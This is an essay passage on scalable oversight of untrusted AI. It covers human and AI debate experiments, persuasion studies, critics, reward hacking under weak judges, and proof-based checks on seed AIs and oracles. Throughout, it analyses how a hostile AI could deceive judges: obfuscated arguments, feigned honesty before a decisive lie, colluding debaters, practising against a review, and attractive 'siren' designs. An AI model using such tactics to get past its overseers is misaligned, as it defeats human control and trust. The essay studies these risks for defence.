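In 2023 volunteers on the online forum LessWrong tried a version of the chess experiment with human advisers. They played two games, and *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first. In each game, a weak player faced a chess program while advised by three stronger players. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know who was who.

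Alex, the first player, had a rating of roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers were at about 1,500 to 1,600. He won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. The liars had suggested mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain his confidence. When the honest adviser mistakenly suggested a bad move, one of the liars talked Alex out of it by claiming it was a plot. Later the honest adviser recommended a strong pawn advance, and Alex turned it down because it looked suspicious.

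Max, the second player, was new to chess, while his advisers were rated about 1,900. He lost. Late in the game, with time running out, one of the liars urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. The advisers could barely discuss anything beyond a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions.

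Two games can't establish an error rate, and Max's trouble with chess notation and the clock also hurt him. Still, the games are consistent with the reasonable worry that honest advice loses its advantage when the judge can't follow the details. A person would be much further behind a superhuman AI than Max was behind his advisers. The players were also guaranteed one honest adviser out of three, an advantage that the owners of a single oracle lack.

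### How far words can move people

An AI can become better at misleading people without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots on human feedback: people rate answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that such training made human evaluators accept wrong answers more often. The training rewards whatever raters approve of, including errors they fail to notice. A hostile oracle could look for such errors deliberately. The evaluators in this study misjudged answers but were not persuaded to do anything, so the study provides little evidence about whether reading an oracle's answers is dangerous in itself.

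The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI systems by about 13. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

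The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the AI was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt their partner had lied or made things up.

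An oracle's owners could therefore make its answers less persuasive by keeping them short and reading them slowly. The answers could still do harm, because the limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. The owners also shouldn't count on sensing when a fluent explanation is false.

But the experiment was very different from what Christiano feared, which was that a textbook written by an untrusted AI could take over its reader's mind. The participants were giving opinions on policy in a paid survey, with no design to test and no warning that their partner might want to harm them. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate study, the AI did change what people did with real money. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, it raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. But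 that choice is very different from deciding whether to connect a confined AI to the internet.

Relying on a single clever adviser is also dangerous when a question has a right answer. In a set-up researchers call *consultancy*, one expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and a judge decides whether to accept it. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants. Because half of the consultants' answers were wrong, this made the judges less accurate.

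### Setting one AI against another

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the judge a second AI that argues for the opposite answer. The judge decides who won, and each AI's training rewards it for winning. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a small point.

Suppose a company has made a million payments, and an AI claims that they total £50 million. A second AI says this is wrong. The judge can't add up a million numbers, so the first AI has to give a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to £50 million. If £50 million is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too. The second AI picks a wrong one, and the first AI has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single payment, because 2²⁰ is just over a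 million, and the judge compares the first AI's figure for it with the receipt. The honest side wins, because the figure will match if the first AI told the truth, whichever halves the second AI picked, and won't match if the original total was false.

The same narrowing can work for less orderly disputes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe one AI that has written a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a code library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

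The 2018 proposal also includes a theorem that a judge with only polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Certificates alone are enough to verify a true "yes" in NP, but PSPACE also includes questions about games, such as whether White can force a win within a hundred moves on a very large board. No short list of moves proves that White can, since White needs an answer to everything Black might do. A debate settles the question by having one AI play White and the other Black. If White can force a win, an optimal White wins however Black plays, and the judge only has to check that the moves were legal and look at the final position.

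"Optimal" is a strong assumption, because it means each debater finds its best move however much computation that takes. The debaters must also want to win, and the judge must get the last step right. Real AIs have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a dishonest AI, debating an honest one before a judge, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both AIs know from a quick mathematical test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. The dishonest AI divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which. The honest AI has to guess, and it has to guess again each time its opponent divides the chosen range further.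 It will almost certainly end up choosing a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will then side with the dishonest AI.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know it contains a flaw, but neither can locate it. A judge could use the quick test for primes directly, but most questions, such as whether a battery will be safe in five years, have no such shortcut. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it had arisen on its own in experiments. One remedy is to make the debaters write out their complete argument in steps a person could check. An honest debater then needs only a reasonable amount of computation to win, but the written argument may be enormous.

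Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other, in proportion to his error.

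In the example of the prime number, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't find the bad range either. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing from her obfuscation. More generally, the paper proves that Bob can keep Alice from profiting from his errors if he uses somewhat more computation than she does. This holds only if she divides each claim into a few parts, because the computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

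Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat some true arguments. To prevent this, Alice's argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

For instance, two thirds of the studies of a drug might find that it works, and Alice might claim that most of the research supports it. Her claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold is far less stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion could be certain to be false.

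A long proof is a chain of this kind, and so is the claim that a program has no security hole, because one flaw defeats it. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim whether or not it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to err towards false rejection. Alice could make her argument about a program more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, but a hostile programmer could hide the flaw where none of the tests would reach it.

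The guarantee has other limits. With ρ = 4 and five levels of division, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/4,096 of a point, while up to a whole point is at stake in the last round. Developers might need many debates to detect such a small reward among the random gains and losses. The theorem also concerns the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, so an AI that was right about 999 questions but wrong about the design of an AGI would still score well.

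The theorem's own proof shows how hard it is to check a chain of reasoning. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### What happens when people judge debates

The early trials of debate gave mixed results. In the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges answer questions about the story, and the judges did better still when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. But the debaters could quote the hidden text, so some of the benefit may have come from the evidence they found for the judge. The same year, a team led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind tested debates in which AI judges had all the information. These judges didn't consistently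 do better than when they answered the questions alone. The owners of an oracle are closer to the second situation, since they usually have the whole design and need help understanding it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved people's accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3%. People were right 70.1% of the time with debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs.

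*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used stronger debaters and 507 human participants. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements.

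| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, each person alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped the people who read it, but the 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because they started below the 50% expected from tossing a coin and ended below 58%. The five experimental conditions averaged only about a hundred participants each, so the nine-point gap between debate and the single adviser could be due to chance.

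People's confidence was only a rough guide to whether they were right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate, 61.3% were correct after reading it. About a quarter of the group rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of these people were correct.

These rates are hundreds of times too high for anyone who can accept only one unsafe answer in a thousand. More judges could help if their errors were independent. If each were right 57.6% of the time, a majority vote among about 400 of them would then be wrong only about once in a thousand votes. But people who read the same debate don't make independent errors. On some questions, which a hostile oracle would look for, most readers will find the false argument more convincing, and adding judges makes the majority more likely to choose it.

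Increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference either, in any of the arrangements that Carro and colleagues tried. Panels made of copies of one model became less accurate when they had to discuss the question and agree on an answer, because members with the right answer switched to a wrong one too easily. Among single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though the fall could be due to chance.

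These trials can be read more favourably. The participants read short, complete arguments, and nobody narrowed the dispute to one receipt or one software version. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how well people would judge a single small step, which is what the 2018 theory requires. They do show that a few hundred words from each side are not enough.

Debate also depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued better for positions they already held. It treats this as preliminary support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Nobody knows whether that will remain true of much more capable models, which might lie as fluently as they tell the truth.

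### Critics that point to the flaw

An AI critic may help a judge without a whole debate. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained AI critics to review code that other models had written, and the critics helped people find bugs. The critics also reported some bugs that didn't exist. These false reports waste a reviewer's time but do little other harm if the reviewer runs the program before believing the critic.

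AI judges don't always check the answers they are given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model write a program or solve a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tested, cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often.

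In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less often once there was a critic, and treated its objections as opinions to summarise. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference in any pair, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as a hypothesis. The owners of an oracle can still measure in advance whether their critic is better than their judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A hostile critic could do well in that test and withhold its objections later.

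Critics also have to improve as the systems they criticise improve. According to Elasky and colleagues, earlier research found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. In other research, every kind of oversight tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the gap between the overseer and the stronger system grew.

Training puts more pressure on the judge than a single test does, because the debaters can learn its weaknesses over thousands of attempts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score kept rising while its real accuracy fell. Adding a critic, played by the same model, largely prevented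 this. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic also learned to cheat by writing longer and longer objections. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Hackenburg's team also found that an AI's persuasive advantage depended on how much it wrote. A word limit is therefore a sensible precaution for human judges as well, although they sometimes need a longer explanation.

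### What the judge still has to trust

A person who uses debate or AI critics doesn't have to believe any single AI. In that sense, Drexler is right that people can get reliable answers from untrustworthy systems. But they have to take more on trust than they would with a formal proof, where the checker gives the same verdict regardless of the prover's goals. A debate reliably favours the truth only if the debaters are really trying to win.

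Each AI must therefore put winning the debate ahead of influencing what people do after it. In a limited test of this, Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to behave badly, and debate training overcame the instructions. That is encouraging, but a model that follows a bad instruction is easier to correct than one with a hidden goal of its own. An AI whose goal was to get people to build a certain AGI might debate honestly for years and then lose one debate on purpose.

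The helpers must also not share that goal. Carro's team and Kenton's both had one model play both sides, which is convenient for research but would be risky with a hostile AI. If both copies wanted the owners to accept a dangerous design, the critic could raise minor objections and then concede, much as Christiano's genies could withhold proofs without communicating. Models from different developers would be safer if their goals really differ.

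Honest helpers can also all miss the same problem. Two truthful chemists debating a new refrigerant in 1930 would have discussed whether it was toxic or flammable, but neither would have mentioned the ozone layer. A second opinion adds little when both advisers have the same gaps in their knowledge, and this is equally true of AIs that do alignment research.

Finally, the judge has to get the last step right. Comparing a payment with a receipt is easy, but deciding whether an AI's conduct counts as manipulation is much harder. A judge can confirm a reported bug without trusting the critic, but a judge who accepts a program because the critic found no bugs is trusting the critic to have searched well and reported honestly.

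## Does the same limit bind people who write a seed AI?

Someone who finds all these checks too weak for the design of an AGI can stop asking the oracle for one and write a seed AI instead. The authors of a seed AI know who wrote the code and what each part is for. But they still have to decide whether to run it, and a short argument suggests that they are no better placed than an oracle's owners:

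1. To launch a seed AI responsibly, its authors need good grounds for thinking it safe.
2. Grounds that are good enough for their own design would be good enough for an identical design from an oracle.
3. People can't get such grounds for an oracle's design.

If all three are true, the authors can't get good grounds for their own design either, and they shouldn't launch it.

Almost everyone would agree that people who write a seed AI need good grounds for launching it, though how good depends on the alternative. If a rival is about to launch an AI with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, they might reasonably launch one with a 10% chance. But people could apply the same lower standard to a design from an oracle, so it isn't a difference between writing a seed AI and using an oracle's design.

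People's grounds for trusting a design can include where it came from, even though identical programs do the same things on identical computers. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published a method for generating random numbers, Dual_EC_DRBG, which relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. The next year, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output. If someone had picked the same points at random, nobody would have known that number, and this attack would have been impractical. NIST dropped the method in 2014, after press reports that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened it.

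The second premise is therefore true of grounds that come from the design itself, such as a formal proof, but not of grounds that come from its history. People who write a seed AI have some of both. They know that nobody planted a backdoor, at least if they wrote all the code themselves, because planting one is deliberate. But their good intentions are no evidence that they avoided accidental weaknesses, which are ordinary bugs.

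### The 2010 exchange

Christiano expected researchers to need much the same test whether they wrote a friendly AI themselves or got one from an untrusted oracle such as Hal. In the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he called a program that certifies friendliness "basically the weakest possible thing a friendliness researcher could hope for". The program has to recognise only AIs of one special form. To prove that any AI is friendly, researchers would have to settle on axioms and rules of proof, and a computer could use the same rules to check a proof from Hal.

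This is correct, but a checker for one special form might accept only the AI that the researchers have already built, and they don't need Hal to design that one. Christiano's scheme needs a checker that also accepts designs nobody has found yet.

Yudkowsky replied that the scheme would be useful only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and could prove an AI friendly even if a hostile superintelligence had built it, but couldn't build a friendly AI directly. He thought this combination was very unlikely. He wrote that the proofs he had in mind for a seed AI wouldn't work on a finished AI from a hostile source, which would require considerably stronger proofs.

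Unlike checks on an untrusted oracle's answers, the proofs in Yudkowsky's plan start with a program written by reasonably trustworthy people. This first program isn't very clever, and they give it good goals. Before each change to its own code, the program proves certain things about the change so that the next version keeps those goals. Yudkowsky imagined a billion such changes. If the first version is friendly and every change preserves friendliness, the last version is friendly too. But the proofs don't establish that the first version is friendly, so the programmers' good intentions are still "necessary, and assumed, beyond the parts that are proved".

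Yudkowsky wanted proofs because he thought a project without them would fail, however good its intentions. He complained that people who heard the word "prove" assumed he distrusted the programmers or wanted absolute certainty. Arithmetic supports him. If each change to the AI had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, a billion changes would have about a 63% chance of corrupting them. Keeping the total below 0.1% would require a chance per change below about one in a trillion, which no realistic amount of testing could establish.

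A finished AI from a hostile superintelligence has no trusted first version, so there would be no good intentions for these proofs to preserve. Another participant suggested giving the oracle a trusted starting point. People would write a program X that they know to be friendly and a list of permitted changes that keep it friendly. The oracle would submit its AI along with the sequence of changes that turns X into it. The arbiter would apply the changes one at a time and check whether the result matched the submitted AI, so the oracle's motives wouldn't matter, as with any formal proof.

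This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, but the owners must already have X, and they could simply run it and let it improve itself. The oracle can only save them time, perhaps by finding in hours a sequence of changes that X would take decades to find. That could be valuable in a race with other projects, but someone would still have to write a friendly seed AI.

The suggestion also requires every permitted change to preserve friendliness exactly. Suppose instead that each change shifts the AI's goals by 0.1%, on some scale, in either direction. If X makes a thousand changes for unrelated reasons, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is about 3%. An oracle could pick a thousand changes that all shift the goals the same way, for a total of 100%. Rules good enough for an honest seed AI may therefore be much too loose for an oracle, which is one reason Yudkowsky could be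 right to ask for stronger proofs.

Christiano answered that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. He thought the important question was whether people had a formal language in which they could describe friendliness and a superintelligence could find a proof. He conceded that describing friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem.

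### Can people test what they can't build?

The other readers argued mostly about whether anyone could learn to recognise a friendly AI before learning to build one. One reader imagined equations whose solutions were all code for a friendly AI. This reader accepted that writing the equations was the difficult part, but pointed out that writing them must be easier than both writing and solving them.

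Somebody asked whether this was just the assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The reply was that this assumption isn't enough, because friendliness would also have to be something people learn to certify after they can build a hostile AI but before they can build a friendly one.

The argument about equations assumes that anyone who builds a friendly AI must first write the equations, but people often make good things without being able to define them. Bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anybody could have written equations that only good bread satisfies. People might likewise build a friendly AI by methods that they couldn't use to test someone else's AI. But bakers could taste each loaf and change the recipe, while people who write a seed AI may not get a second attempt.

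A sceptic argued that people who don't know how to build a friendly AI don't understand friendliness well enough to write a trustworthy test for it or decide which AI to release. This objection is good if they can't build one because they can't say precisely what they want, but poor if they can say what they want and just can't find a program that does it. An oracle is useful only in the second case, which is like being able to recognise the factors of a large number without being able to find them.

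Another reader compared the scheme to making space suits for horses, because by the time people could travel to the Moon, they could also build electric rovers. Likewise, people who understood friendliness and intelligence well enough to carry out Christiano's scheme should find it easy to build a friendly AI themselves. The reply was that Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that a friendly AI is far more specific than an AI. If so, people could learn to build an AI long before they understood friendliness. The reply is fair, but it shows only that people may learn to build an oracle before they can build a friendly AI. It gives no reason to think that they will have a test of friendliness by then.

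Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would be able to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one. He added that he and Yudkowsky might both be right, "and then we are in trouble". In that case, people could build an oracle but could not yet verify its design for a friendly AI or produce their own.

### An AI of unknown friendliness

A commenter, D_Alex, asked whether Yudkowsky's low estimate still applied if the first superintelligence was of unknown friendliness rather than hostile. Yudkowsky answered that AIs of "unknown" motivations are known to be hostile from a human point of view. He cited Steve Omohundro's work on the drives most AIs would share. The reasoning is that an AI with almost any goal can use more resources and has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

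The question turned out to be about an AI designed to be friendly but not yet proved friendly. Any seed AI without such a proof is in this position just before its launch. Another commenter suggested imagining an 80% chance that such an AI is friendly.

D_Alex also thought Yudkowsky must agree that a proof of friendliness is easier to verify than to produce. Yudkowsky said this was false. When readers pressed him on why, he said he had tried to write a paragraph or two but gave up because the explanation was too large. Taken literally, his denial is hard to defend, since a computer can check each step of a formal proof mechanically. It makes more sense as a claim about the whole task, in which people would have to create a test that no superintelligence could fool, which might well be harder than carefully building a friendly AI from the start.

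A participant who took Yudkowsky's side argued roughly that people may be able to design an AI that is probably friendly and that, if it is friendly, stays friendly as it modifies itself. The builders would not need an infallible way to recognise friendly AIs in general. This directly challenges the argument's second premise, because their confidence would come partly from how they had made the AI, and they would not have that confidence in a similar-looking design from Hal.

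One commenter suggested combining the two routes. People who write a friendly AI could give an oracle only isolated parts of the problem, where the proof can be checked securely. For instance, they might ask it to prove that a particular rule for changing code never alters the goal stored in one part of the program. They would write everything that needs judgement themselves and use the oracle only for search. Another commenter expected such subproblems to be rare.

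### What a hostile author gains from many tries

How much a design's history matters depends on what kind of check people have. Suppose a review misses one in every thousand flawed designs. If an honest author submits a single flawed design, the review has a 99.9% chance of catching it.

Now suppose a hostile oracle has a copy of the review and can try designs against it before it submits one. If each flawed design passes with probability *m*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* designs passes is

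1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With *m* = 0.001 and *n* = 10,000, this is about 0.99995. The oracle is almost certain to find a flawed design that passes, and it needs about a thousand tries on average. It then submits only that design, so the owners see a perfect record. To hold the oracle's chance to 0.1% over 10,000 tries, the review could miss at most one flawed design in ten million.

Even this calculation overstates the review's reliability, because it assumes the oracle submits flawed designs at random. A capable oracle could read the review's code, find which flaws it misses, and submit a design with one of those flaws.

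*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an AI that can do evil only by choosing which possible future worlds to show people. It designs a world that seems irresistibly attractive but hides hideous features. At first, this world might seem complicated, wrong and scary, with a hint of something intriguing that makes people want to look further. Reviewers who distrust designs that look too good could therefore be fooled by one that includes a few obvious faults for them to find.

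The owners can try to keep the review secret so that the oracle can't practise on it. They can do this with a set of tests, but tests are likely to have gaps. They can't do it with a formal proof, because the oracle has to know the statement and the axioms to prove anything, but a proof doesn't need secrecy. If the statement captures everything that matters and the checker is sound, no flawed design can pass, however many times the oracle tries.

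They can also use more than one review. If two reviews like this one made independent mistakes, an oracle with 10,000 tries would get a flawed design past both only about 1% of the time, though a million tries would raise that to about 63%. In the 2010 discussion, someone noted that two checkers might do even better, because a trick that works on one could be exposed by the other. If the oracle must send both the same text, and they expect different programming languages, anything that takes control of one will crash the other. A critic answered that nobody could be confident that two checkers were different enough to justify multiplying their chances of being fooled.

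Honest authors don't choose the flawed designs that are most likely to pass, but they may produce a lot of flawed ones. Suppose they keep writing designs until one passes the same review, which misses one flawed design in a thousand and passes every safe one. If a share *s* of their designs is safe, the probability that the design they end up with is unsafe is

(1 − *s*)*m* / ((1 − *s*)*m* + *s*).

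| Share of the authors' designs that are safe | Chance that a design that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 4 in 5 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

With the commenter's figure of 80%, the review would be good enough for authors who could lose a thousand times what they stand to gain. They could use it on their own design while refusing to use it on an oracle's. But if only one in a million of their designs is safe, almost every design that looked safe would have a flaw the review had missed. They would then be hardly better off than the oracle's owners, even though nobody is trying to deceive them.

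Nobody knows the real value of *s*. Yudkowsky's view that friendliness is a very small target implies that *s* is tiny for people who don't know what they are doing, and that only a proper theory could raise it. Someone who thinks that well-meant designs usually turn out roughly as intended will expect *s* to be much higher. Whether authors can rely on an imperfect check depends largely on who is right about this, though the disagreement has little to do with oracles.

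People who write a seed AI can also lower their chances of making it safe by how they respond to failures. Finding and correcting the cause of a failure makes later designs more likely to be safe. But if they only make small changes until a design passes review, they are searching for gaps in the review almost as an oracle would, though unintentionally.

### Why an AI can't simply vouch for its successor

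A seed AI faces a further difficulty because it has to approve new versions of itself. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, observed that he couldn't write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. If he could work out exactly what they would do, he would be as intelligent as they were. MIRI's researchers coined the term "Vingean reflection" for the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor without predicting its actions. The AI has to reason from the successor's goals and methods instead.

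One natural method is for each version to act only when it has proved the action safe. The AI could then argue that its successor will prove every action safe before taking it, and that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the AI from completing this argument.

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for the statement that T proves P. One might expect T to be able to prove □P → P, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true", for every statement P. Löb's theorem implies that it can't, unless T is inconsistent:

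If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can prove "if P is provable in T, then P" only if T can already prove P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, constructed by a method of Gödel's so that T proves L equivalent to □L → P, or "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves □L, since it can verify its own proofs, and from L and □L it proves P. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves □L → □P. The theorem assumes that T proves □P → P. Together these yield □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so T proves L without the supposition. T therefore also proves □L, and hence P.

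Suppose a seed AI reasons in T and considers handing over to a faster successor that also reasons in T. The seed AI knows that the successor would open a valve at a power station, for example, only if T proves that doing so is safe. To conclude that opening the valve is safe, the seed AI must be able to infer "it is true" from "T proves it". By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It would therefore have to prove the safety of every action the successor might take, but it wanted a successor partly to find and justify actions that it couldn't.

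Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve of successors that resemble them, much as copies of one tile can cover a floor. The AI can't prove in this way that such a successor is safe, even if it is, so an AI that requires proof won't improve itself unless its programmers relax the rule.

### Partial remedies

A formal system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the AI reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor.

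The main drawback is that each version accepts fewer proofs than the one before, although the AI is supposed to be improving. Running out of systems is a smaller problem, because the programmers could start at a billion instead of a hundred. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, later constructed an endless sequence of true theories, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough for some purposes. If a consistent theory of this kind proves that a program will never break a certain rule, and anyone could detect a violation by running the program, then the program never breaks it. But the sequence relies on a logical trick, and it is unclear whether a practical AI could use anything like it.

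Trusting its successors too much can be as harmful for an AI as trusting them too little. Yudkowsky found that an AI that assumes its successors' proofs are correct can run into the procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an AI has to make sure that a button eventually gets pressed. On the first day, it reasons that it needn't press the button, because it will hand over to a successor that acts only after proving that the button will get pressed. The successor reasons the same way on the second day, and so does every later one. The button never gets pressed, even though each AI has what looks like a proof that it will be.

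Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can consistently hold beliefs about its own probabilities that are accurate to within an arbitrarily small error. They proved that such a system exists but didn't show how to compute one. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It also learns to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more.

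This is much closer to the way people trust their future judgement, but it doesn't yet solve the problem for a seed AI. The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, and the algorithm needs far too much computation. The guarantees also concern beliefs about mathematics, whereas the people writing a seed AI need to know that a successor will act well in the world.

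People who write a seed AI can avoid part of the difficulty by doing some of the approving themselves, because they aren't confined to T. They can use the standard axioms of set theory, for instance, to prove that every theorem of ordinary arithmetic is true. They could therefore vouch once for a small checker that accepts proofs in arithmetic, forbid the AI to alter it, and let the AI rewrite everything else. The rewritten parts, however clever, could act only by sending the checker a proof that the action was safe. These parts would play the role of Hal, and the fixed checker would play the role of the arbiter.

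That would make the AI safer, but it could never improve the parts its authors had fixed. These would include the definition of a safe action and the description of the world that the proofs rely on, and any mistakes in them would be permanent. The authors would also have to prevent the rewritten parts from affecting the world in ways that bypass the checker, as an oracle's owners must.

### Who faces which obstacle

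The obstacles to making AI safe don't all apply to the same people. In a discussion of *How much friendliness is enough*, a commenter attributes to Yudkowsky the view that safety requires writing down a goal whose fulfilment would really be good, and finding a way to keep an AI from changing that goal through many rounds of self-improvement. People who want to check an AI design also face authors who may be hostile and designs too large or obscure to understand.

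Neither an oracle nor a trusted team can prove that an AI meets a standard nobody has stated. This problem even affects people who only want to build a safe oracle. The same commenter asked which is easier to formalise, an instruction to prove the Riemann hypothesis without leaving the box or one to do whatever humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone replied that the two were about equally hard.

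A gap in the specification is nevertheless more dangerous when the design comes from an oracle. Given the incomplete specification for sorting lists, an honest programmer would still write a program that sorts, because that is obviously what the customer wants. A hostile programmer could write one that always returns an empty list. Honest programmers fill gaps with what they believe people meant, which helps as long as people have a fairly clear idea of what they mean, but people may not have a clear idea of what they want from an AGI that could reshape the world.

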